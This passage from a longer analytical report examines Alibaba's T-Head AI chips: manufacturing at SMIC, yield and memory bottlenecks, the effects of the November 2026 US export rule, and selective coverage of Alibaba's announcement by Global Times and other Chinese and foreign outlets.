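The closest Alibaba has come to an answer is Wu's remark in August that the M890 generation was T-Head's first "fully domestic" one. The company's launch statement in May named no foundry, manufacturing process or memory supplier. The technology blog devtake, in *Alibaba's new Zhenwu M890 chip is 3x faster*, called SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process "the working assumption". (Such names are labels for generations of technology. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

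The most specific account comes from a weak source, a July 2026 column by a pseudonymous TMTPost contributor, *华为43%，寒武11%*. According to the column, T-Head had moved its orders back from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and was getting only 5% to 8% of N+2, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class line. The column gives no source for that share, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. Huawei's share is 43% in the headline, but the text gives it 15,000 of the line's 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21%.

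SMIC has said that it doesn't make GPUs or other main AI chips, according to *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article, like most of the industry, still treats SMIC as the only Chinese foundry that can make them in volume.

*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (Zheng Chenye, Economic Observer, 2026) quotes a supply-chain source who expects T-Head to deliver more AI chips in 2027 than any Chinese designer except Huawei. That forecast seems inconsistent with the column, which puts Cambricon ahead of T-Head at SMIC. T-Head may have won a larger share since July, or the column may be wrong.

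The V900 is very likely to come from a Chinese foundry too, because American rules make it difficult for a foreign foundry to produce such a chip for Alibaba. SMIC could use its N+2 process or the newer N+3. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reported that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip showed N+3 to be 38% behind Intel's 18A in transistor density.

### Yield

A foundry prints many copies of a design on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, it is roughly

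yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

If a wafer has one defect for every 10 square centimetres, a die of 1 square centimetre, about the size of a phone chip, has a 90% yield, and a 300-millimetre wafer gives about 580 good ones. A die of 8 square centimetres, near the largest that chip-printing machines can make, has a 45% yield, and the wafer gives only 29. T-Head hasn't published the M890's die size, but chips of its type are usually large.

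Estimates of SMIC's yield vary widely. Huxiu reports that Goldman Sachs assumed a yield of 23% for SMIC's advanced processes in 2026, rising to 50% in 2030. The TMTPost columnist thought it had already passed 50% in 2025. They may be counting different things, since designers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a lower grade. Zheng's supply-chain source says Chinese AI chip companies all do this to some extent.

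SMIC is also slow, because it can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses and has to expose the same layer several times with older ones. According to the columnist, a wafer takes two to three times as long to make as at TSMC and costs 40% to 50% more.

Even so, one training run needs few wafers. The example run for a model of Qwen4-Max's size uses 17,000 M890s, which would take about 1,200 wafers at 64 large dies per wafer and a 23% yield. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so the run would use about 2% of one month's capacity. T-Head's main difficulty is that Huawei, Cambricon, a dozen others and the makers of phone chips want the same production line all year.

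### Memory and packaging

Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese semiconductor site ICTIME, told Zheng that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest bottleneck for AI chips, ahead of advanced manufacturing. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. If each stack holds 24 gigabytes, an M890 needs six stacks and a V900 needs nine.

Lin said Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had reserved nearly all of the 2027 supply of HBM3E, the newer version, and that HBM3 would become much scarcer too. Chinese designers may have to turn to CXMT, the only company in mainland China that makes ordinary working memory (DRAM) on a large scale. In May 2026, China Electronics News reported that CXMT was still developing HBM3 and planned to mass-produce it in 2027.

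That casts doubt on the "fully domestic" claim. If the M890 has HBM3, as Digital Citizen reported, its memory in 2026 was probably foreign, perhaps from stocks that Alibaba or its suppliers built up before Washington restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* describes a teardown that found foreign processor dies and memory in an earlier chip that was also supposed to be homegrown. Wu may have meant only the M890's processor. Alternatively, CXMT may have supplied early batches, or the memory may be an older type.

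The V900 needs 50% more memory than the M890. But if it really is three times as fast, each gigabyte of scarce memory will support twice as much computing.

Advanced packaging uses thousands of very fine connections to join the processor and its memory on a shared base. One bad connection can ruin a good processor and all the memory around it. Zheng reports less pressure in packaging than in memory or wafers, partly because Chinese packaging companies are expanding quickly. One of them, JCET, raised its planned investment for 2026 from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan.

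The scarcest of the three sets the limit:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity).

In a made-up case, T-Head has 300,000 good M890 dies, 1.2 million memory stacks and room to package 250,000 chips. The memory is enough for only 200,000 chips, and a 95% packaging yield leaves 190,000 that work. More wafers from SMIC would not raise that number, because memory is the limit.

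### What 560,000 chips includes

Alibaba said on 20 May 2026 that T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips and that more than 400 external customers in 20 industries were using them. TechNode put the number of customers above 650 by early August but gave no newer total for chips.

The 560,000 figure covers every Zhenwu model since the line began. Alibaba published that number the day it launched the M890, so nearly all of those chips must be older models. Many went to outside customers, so Qwen's researchers can't use them.

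It is also not a good guide to future output. If the M890 is the first fully domestic generation, T-Head presumably relied on foreign suppliers for at least part of the earlier chips. That would fit the columnist's account of orders moving back from TSMC. SMIC may not be able to match that volume.

Alibaba has not published how many M890s T-Head has made since the spring, how many went to customers or to inference, or how many of the rest are in one cluster. An outsider would need these numbers to work out how many M890s are available for Qwen.

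The TMTPost column allows a very rough estimate, as it puts SMIC's output at 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. A share of 5% to 8% would give T-Head 130,000 to 208,000 chips a year, or 65,000 to 104,000 in the six months between the M890's launch and Wu's announcement. The example run needs 17,000 M890s, or 34,000 if their reported speed assumes sparsity. Alibaba would have to set aside between a sixth and a half of six months' production. That is feasible if it gives its own models priority, but it would leave customers noticeably short of chips.

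### The November rule and foreign foundries

The rule that restricted rented computing in November also closed the easiest way for Chinese designers to use advanced foreign foundries. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security had told foundries and packaging companies to presume that logic chips, the kind that process data, fell under its AI chip controls if they were made at 16 nanometres or below.

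According to Zheng, mainland designers had three ways round that presumption. They could ask the bureau to classify a chip in advance, or have either the foundry or an approved packaging company certify that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule ends both kinds of certification for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in mainland China and several other places. These companies now need an advance classification or an individual licence. Foundries may no longer judge a chip's performance by the customer's own specifications, as Morales (2026) explained in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

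The bureau also keeps a list of approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, whose chips are exempt from the presumption. Mainland companies can't apply to join the list.

TSMC reacted at once. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said the company had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, but didn't name them.

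Samsung also suspended some shipments. It already could not fill all its Chinese orders, as Feng Ning reported in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (2026), and in July it had raised its 4-nanometre prices for mainland customers by 10% to 15%.

The M890 itself probably loses little. Mujtaba compared it to Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion transistors, and a similar chip would have been well over the limit for certification anyway. T-Head's supporting chips may be more affected. Zheng says some high-speed switch chips lost their exemption, and an M890 supernode can't work without T-Head's ICN switches. The AL128 rack also uses T-Head's Yitian processors. The first Yitian, in 2021, was a 5-nanometre design that no Chinese foundry could have made at the time. Alibaba has not said who makes the switches or processors now, or whether it has classifications for them.

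The larger effect on T-Head may be more competition for capacity at Chinese foundries. Designers that lose TSMC or Samsung will turn to them, though moving takes months because each foundry has its own design rules and the customer has to rework and retest the chip. T-Head will be ahead of these designers if SMIC already makes its chips.

Demand is also moving back to China. Zheng reports that Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or built overseas training clusters approaching 100,000 chips, mainly B200s and similar models. Matching 100,000 B200s would take about 420,000 M890s at their reported speed, which is twice the upper estimate given above for T-Head's yearly output.

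### 2027 and 2028

Wu's prediction that these will be the tightest years for computing power in China matches what the foundries report. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it had slowed its own research to fill urgent orders and that wafers would remain very scarce in 2027. Popular manufacturing equipment takes 16 to 24 months to arrive, so a machine SMIC ordered in November 2026 might come between March and November 2028. Engineers would then have to install and tune it.

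Lin told Zheng that Chinese foundries had already allocated almost all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that they would not add substantial capacity until the second half. T-Head plans to start mass production of the V900 in the first quarter. It presumably reserved wafers before announcing that date, but it will find it hard to get more until the summer. Huxiu quotes Zhao as saying that SMIC gives customers with existing commitments priority over a newcomer offering a higher price. This policy protects whatever T-Head has reserved, but also Huawei's much larger allocation.

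Reuters' sources, in a report carried by AsiaOne, likewise said that domestic production couldn't keep pace with demand. Three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

Wu was more hopeful about Alibaba than about China as a whole. He expected T-Head's production to rise in 2027 or 2028 and cloud growth to recover in 2028, even though he also expected 2028 to be one of the two tightest years for chip supply. Growth could still recover that year if T-Head's supply improves faster than everyone else's, or if the shortage eases late in the year. Goldman Sachs expects a much longer shortage. According to Huxiu, it forecasts that Chinese foundries will still meet only two-thirds of domestic demand for advanced wafers of all kinds in 2035.

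### Capital spending and margins

Alibaba can afford more chips than it can get. At the end of September, it had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments (Chen Ting, *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*, 2026). Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, was negative 34.5 billion yuan that quarter, compared with negative 21.8 billion a year earlier. At that rate, its cash and liquid investments would last about three and a half years, not counting its debts.

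Alibaba attributed the larger outflow mainly to cloud infrastructure. Capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan. The company's reasons included faster expansion, more ordinary processors for AI agents, the timing of purchases and higher prices for chip components. Because of those higher prices, some of the extra spending added no computing power.

The cloud division's adjusted operating margin was 14.5% in the quarter. Wu forecasts much better margins by 2028 as T-Head's chips replace purchased ones. The forecast is sound in principle, because Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue as gross profit, and Alibaba doesn't have to pay that margin on its own chips. But Alibaba does have to cover T-Head's design costs, SMIC's expensive wafers and the dies that fail. It also needs several M890s, and the electricity to run them, to do the work of one B200. The saving will depend heavily on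 yield and volume.

### The T-Head listing

T-Head has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, National Business Daily reported. A confidential application lets regulators examine the draft prospectus before investors see it. For now, outsiders know little about T-Head's finances. TrendForce, citing Jiemian News, noted that T-Head's revenue is so closely tied to Alibaba Cloud that outsiders can hardly judge whether it would be profitable alone.

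A flagship Qwen model trained on T-Head's chips would be an excellent advertisement for the share sale. The "fully domestic" label also helps. According to the TMTPost columnist, who cites The Information, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin was left out of an official catalogue of secure AI chips because it had relied on Samsung. The November rule also gives investors reason to care where a chip comes from. Shares in Biren, a Chinese chip designer listed in Hong Kong, fell almost 25% on 25 November.

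The listing is a good reason to discount claims that outsiders can't test, such as the V900 being China's most powerful AI chip, but a weaker reason to doubt that Qwen's training has begun. Wu told investors in Alibaba, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, that it had, and a false statement about a present fact could lead to lawsuits and penalties. Those risks don't require him to say how many chips Alibaba is using or how much of the training runs on them, and an owner preparing a share sale has little to gain from disclosing a small number.

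## How did Chinese state media present the announcement?

Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, presented Qwen's training on T-Head chips as one of several recent advances by China's AI companies. Its English-language article of 19 November 2026 doesn't mention Nvidia, the November rule or Wu's warnings about the coming year. The paper had covered the rule two days earlier but treated it as a separate subject from Alibaba's chips. China's state-owned business press, which writes for investors, discussed the risks more openly.

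### Who controls Global Times

The People's Daily, the official newspaper of the party's Central Committee, owns Global Times through its publishing house. Global Times began in Chinese in 1993 and added an English edition in 2009, when the government was trying to compete with foreign media for readers abroad. It is best known for nationalist commentary.

Not every article in a party-owned newspaper is a statement of policy. Observers inside and outside China generally consider the People's Daily a better guide to the leadership's views than Global Times. Hu Xijin, who edited Global Times until 2021, thought it was more important than that and said it printed what officials thought but would not say in public. His claim is much less likely to be true of an item about a company's quarterly results than of an editorial about the United States.

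The paper's facts also need checking. In 2016 even China's own internet regulator accused it of fabricating news.

### A story about the whole industry

Global Times published the article without a byline at 22:47 Beijing time, less than three hours after the call began. The article's first sentence makes clear that training was still going on, though a reader could take "trained on in-house chips" in the headline to mean that the model was finished.

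Only the first four of the article's fourteen paragraphs are about Alibaba. They cover the training, the chip roadmap, Wu's plans for domestic computing and the quarter's revenue. The rest is mainly a round-up of news from Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, the start-up also called Z.AI:

- Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token.
- Tencent's Hy4 flash has 224 billion and uses 12 billion.
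- Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor. The company credits post-training for most of the improvement, including a 50% gain in coding.

The paper concluded that Chinese developers were improving their models, cutting inference costs and finding new uses for AI at the same time. It also reported that competition was shifting from size alone to cost, post-training and "domestic computing adaptation". Baidu's and Tencent's models are reasonable examples of attention to cost, and Zhipu's is an example of post-training. But the article gives no information about the chips that these companies used, so its only evidence for an industry-wide move to Chinese chips is Alibaba's announcement.

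A shortage of computing power would encourage the same practices. Models that use few parameters for each token need less arithmetic, and developers that reuse a base model avoid pre-training again. Companies with plenty of chips also like to save money, so the releases don't prove that their developers lacked computing power. Still, Global Times did not mention this possibility, although Tencent had discussed it the day before.

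The clearest case of selective reporting in the article is its coverage of Tencent. Global Times cited several favourable figures from the company's announcements, including 35% growth in cloud revenue and more than 10 million daily users for its WorkBuddy agent. It left out Martin Lau's admission, made on the earnings call on 18 November, a day before the article appeared, that the new American rule would delay the next Hunyuan model.

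The paper also quoted Wu selectively. It reported his remark that the pace of model development would become "more controllable" as production expanded in 2027 and 2028, but left out his statement that it was "too early" to know what the restrictions would do to Qwen. It placed the remark directly after his description of domestic computing as the base of Alibaba's technology, which makes it sound like an advantage Alibaba is about to gain. In Fortune, Ganglani put a fuller version of the remark after the "too early" statement, which makes it sound more like a problem Alibaba hopes to solve. Both are fair readings of the remark itself.

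Yet Global Times also left out some of Wu's most flattering claims: that domestic computing was ahead of Alibaba's expectations, that T-Head would supply most of the company's new AI chips, and that most future models would train entirely on domestic hardware. A writer whose only aim was to celebrate Chinese chips would probably have included at least one of them.

### Mistakes in the article

Most of the article's revenue figures match those Chan reported for the Associated Press and Cheng reported for the Beijing News. The mistakes are in the dates and tenses, and seem to come from a hurried translation of Chinese.

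Yicai had published a Chinese brief at 20:12 that closely resembles parts of the Global Times article. The brief describes T-Head's roadmap as 三代, which can mean either "three generations" or "third generation". Global Times calls the roadmap "third-generation" in its first paragraph and, correctly, "three-generation" in its second.

Hurried translation probably also explains why the article puts the J900 in 2027 instead of 2028. The Chinese sentence gives separate years for the V900 and the J900 but uses the verb for entering mass production only once.

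The article also describes the M890 as being "fully launched" later in 2026, though Alibaba had been selling M890 supernodes since August. Chinese verbs have no tense, and Yicai's phrase could refer to a launch that was either finished or still to come. Because this mistake makes T-Head look slower than it was and the J900 mistake makes it look faster, haste is a better explanation for the two than a wish to exaggerate.

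Global Times may not have copied Yicai directly, since both could have used the text of Wu's prepared remarks. The "more controllable" remark isn't in Yicai's brief, so Global Times had at least one other source.

A third slip concerns money. According to Global Times, Alibaba's annual AI revenue "will top $10 billion". The headline of the CFi.CN transcript has it already above that level on an annualised basis, which means scaling up a recent period to a full year. The article's own figure of $2.67 billion for the quarter is enough to check this:

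4 × $2.67 billion = $10.7 billion.

"Will" would be correct for total AI revenue in the financial year ending in March 2027. Xinhua's *Alibaba Q1 revenue rises 9 pct in FY2027* (2026) reports AI revenue of 12.4 billion yuan for April to June. The following quarter brought the first-half total to 30.3 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion. Two more quarters slightly better than the last one would take the year past $10 billion. The writer probably just left out the word "annualised".

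### How Global Times covered the November rule

Two days before its Alibaba article, Global Times reported the Chinese commerce ministry's protest in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That article names Nvidia and includes a threat of countermeasures, but it doesn't name any Chinese company or explain that some had been training models on rented chips abroad. Neither article connects the US restrictions to Alibaba's use of its own chips.

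Xinhua, China's state news agency, also treated the rule as a diplomatic dispute. Its article *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) is mostly the foreign ministry's response. It gives more detail than the Global Times article, including the five countries where exporters now need licences, but it omits the part of the rule most likely to affect Qwen, the limit on computing power for Chinese customers in data centres anywhere abroad.

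Global Times had been discussing American restrictions all year. In June, its article *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) carried an earlier complaint from the commerce ministry, which accused Washington of seriously damaging the interests of Chinese companies. The page links to an opinion piece called "Higher walls, stronger innovation", whose title sums up a popular argument in China that export controls only push the country to make better technology.

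On 11 November, with the rule five days away, Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) argued that more restrictions would hurt the United States. Its example was a possible American ban on new Chinese models of optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fibre-optic cables in data centres. Chinese companies make nearly two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Counterpoint Research. *GT Voice* also complained that some people were using the controversy around Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to stir up fear of Chinese technology.

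So the paper was generally willing to mention Nvidia and export controls. These articles contain official protests, a general claim of harm to Chinese companies and a warning about harm to American ones. None describes a particular Chinese company that expects the controls to delay its next model, which is what Lau had described at Tencent. Four articles are too few to establish a policy, but the omission in the Alibaba story is consistent with the others.

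### The business press and foreign reports

The business press had different priorities. The times below are in Beijing.

| Report | Published | Leads with | Mentions the US rule | Cautions about Alibaba's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yicai | 19 November, 20:12 | Qwen's training on T-Head chips | No | None |
| Global Times | 19 November, 22:47 | Qwen's training on in-house chips | No | None |
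| Chan (AP) | 19 November, 23:40 | Chinese companies' fears about the restrictions | Yes | Possible effect on data centres abroad |
| Cheng (Beijing News) | 20 November, 08:17 | Growth in cloud and AI revenue | No | None |
| Yicai Global | 20 November | Growing use of domestic computing | No | Cloud growth of 30% to 45%, cash outflow |
| Ganglani (Fortune) | 20 November, 20:44 | Domestic chips as a cushion against the restrictions | Yes | Effects on products, supply and Qwen |

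Yicai belongs to the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, and Alibaba bought a 30% stake in it in 2015. Its English service, Yicai Global, reported that Alibaba expected its chips to fully support the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, a date Global Times left out. But it contrasted T-Head's chips only with "externally bought chips", without naming Nvidia. The earlier Chinese brief was similarly vague, reporting that Wu kept his 2030 cloud target after considering "all factors", whereas Ganglani specified the new restrictions. That wording may have been Wu's own.

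Other state-owned outlets were more direct. Cailian Press, which belongs to another Shanghai media group, put Alibaba's assessment of the export rule in a headline at 21:07, well before the Global Times article appeared. 21st Century Business Herald, part of a party-owned group in Guangdong, also reported the 2027 date. National Business Daily led with Wu's prediction of a severe shortage of computing power. Chinese investors could therefore easily read the bad news in Chinese, from publishers that the party or the state controls.

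The Beijing News, which belongs to the party's Beijing committee, paid little attention to the chips. Cheng's report mentioned the V900 but not Qwen's training, even though it covered what Wu said about online shopping on the call. The article would be surprising if party officials had wanted every paper to promote the training announcement.

Xinhua's August report on Alibaba was a routine earnings item, with a few paragraphs of growth figures followed by Wu's statement that the company was well placed to benefit from demand for AI. It did not mention T-Head, Nvidia or export controls, although Wu had talked about Alibaba's chips that same day. No comparable Xinhua report on the November call has been found. A handful of articles cannot represent all of China's state media, which also include the People's Daily itself, China Daily and the broadcaster CCTV.

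The AP story's omission was almost the opposite of the one in Global Times. Chan opened with the American restrictions and quoted Lau on the harm they would do. The story mentioned Qwen4-Max and the V900 but left out an important part of Alibaba's response, that the next Qwen was already training on T-Head chips. Ganglani gave the most balanced account of the six, reporting both Wu's confidence in domestic chips and his warnings.

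### CCTV's comparison with Nvidia in 2025

State media had also promoted T-Head in September 2025, and that time they did mention Nvidia. CCTV described a T-Head processor and Nvidia's H20 as being at a "comparable level", according to Geopolitechs, which was relaying reports in the South China Morning Post and elsewhere.

The chip was probably the 810E, T-Head's main AI chip at the time. If so, the comparison was reasonable and consistent with ChinaTalk's later ratings. But a viewer who didn't know the H20 was deliberately weakened would have overestimated T-Head's chip.

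Geopolitechs interprets T-Head's 72% share of the AI chips at China Unicom's Qinghai data centre as a sign of large-scale use. It attributes the H20 comparison to CCTV, but not the 72% figure. Neither the comparison nor the figure is evidence that the chips could train a large model.

Global Times had no such benchmark in November 2026 because Alibaba had not published a training comparison between the M890 and any Nvidia chip. A comparison with the H200 would also have been much less flattering to the M890 than one with the H20.

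### Possible reasons for the omissions

The simplest explanation is that someone at Global Times quickly wrote up an earnings call from Chinese text that didn't mention the American rule. The translation mistakes and the resemblance to Yicai's brief support this. But it doesn't explain the coverage of Tencent, for which the writer had more time and still used only the good news.

Nothing in the published coverage suggests that higher authorities directed it, though they may have. State-owned business outlets reported the rule's effects on Alibaba the same evening, and Global Times left out several of Wu's proudest claims.

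Editors might also have wanted to avoid the dispute over AI chip curbs for diplomatic reasons. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the dispute came only days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. But Global Times printed the commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures that same week, which suggests the newspaper wasn't avoiding the subject.

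Ordinary editorial taste is a more likely explanation. The English edition exists partly to give foreigners a good impression of China, and an editor there wouldn't need instructions to choose Tencent's user numbers over its president's complaint. This is still a guess, since the article doesn't explain the choice. One reason to doubt it is that Global Times often argues that American restrictions make Chinese technology stronger, and Alibaba's announcement, three days after a new restriction, would have been an ideal example.
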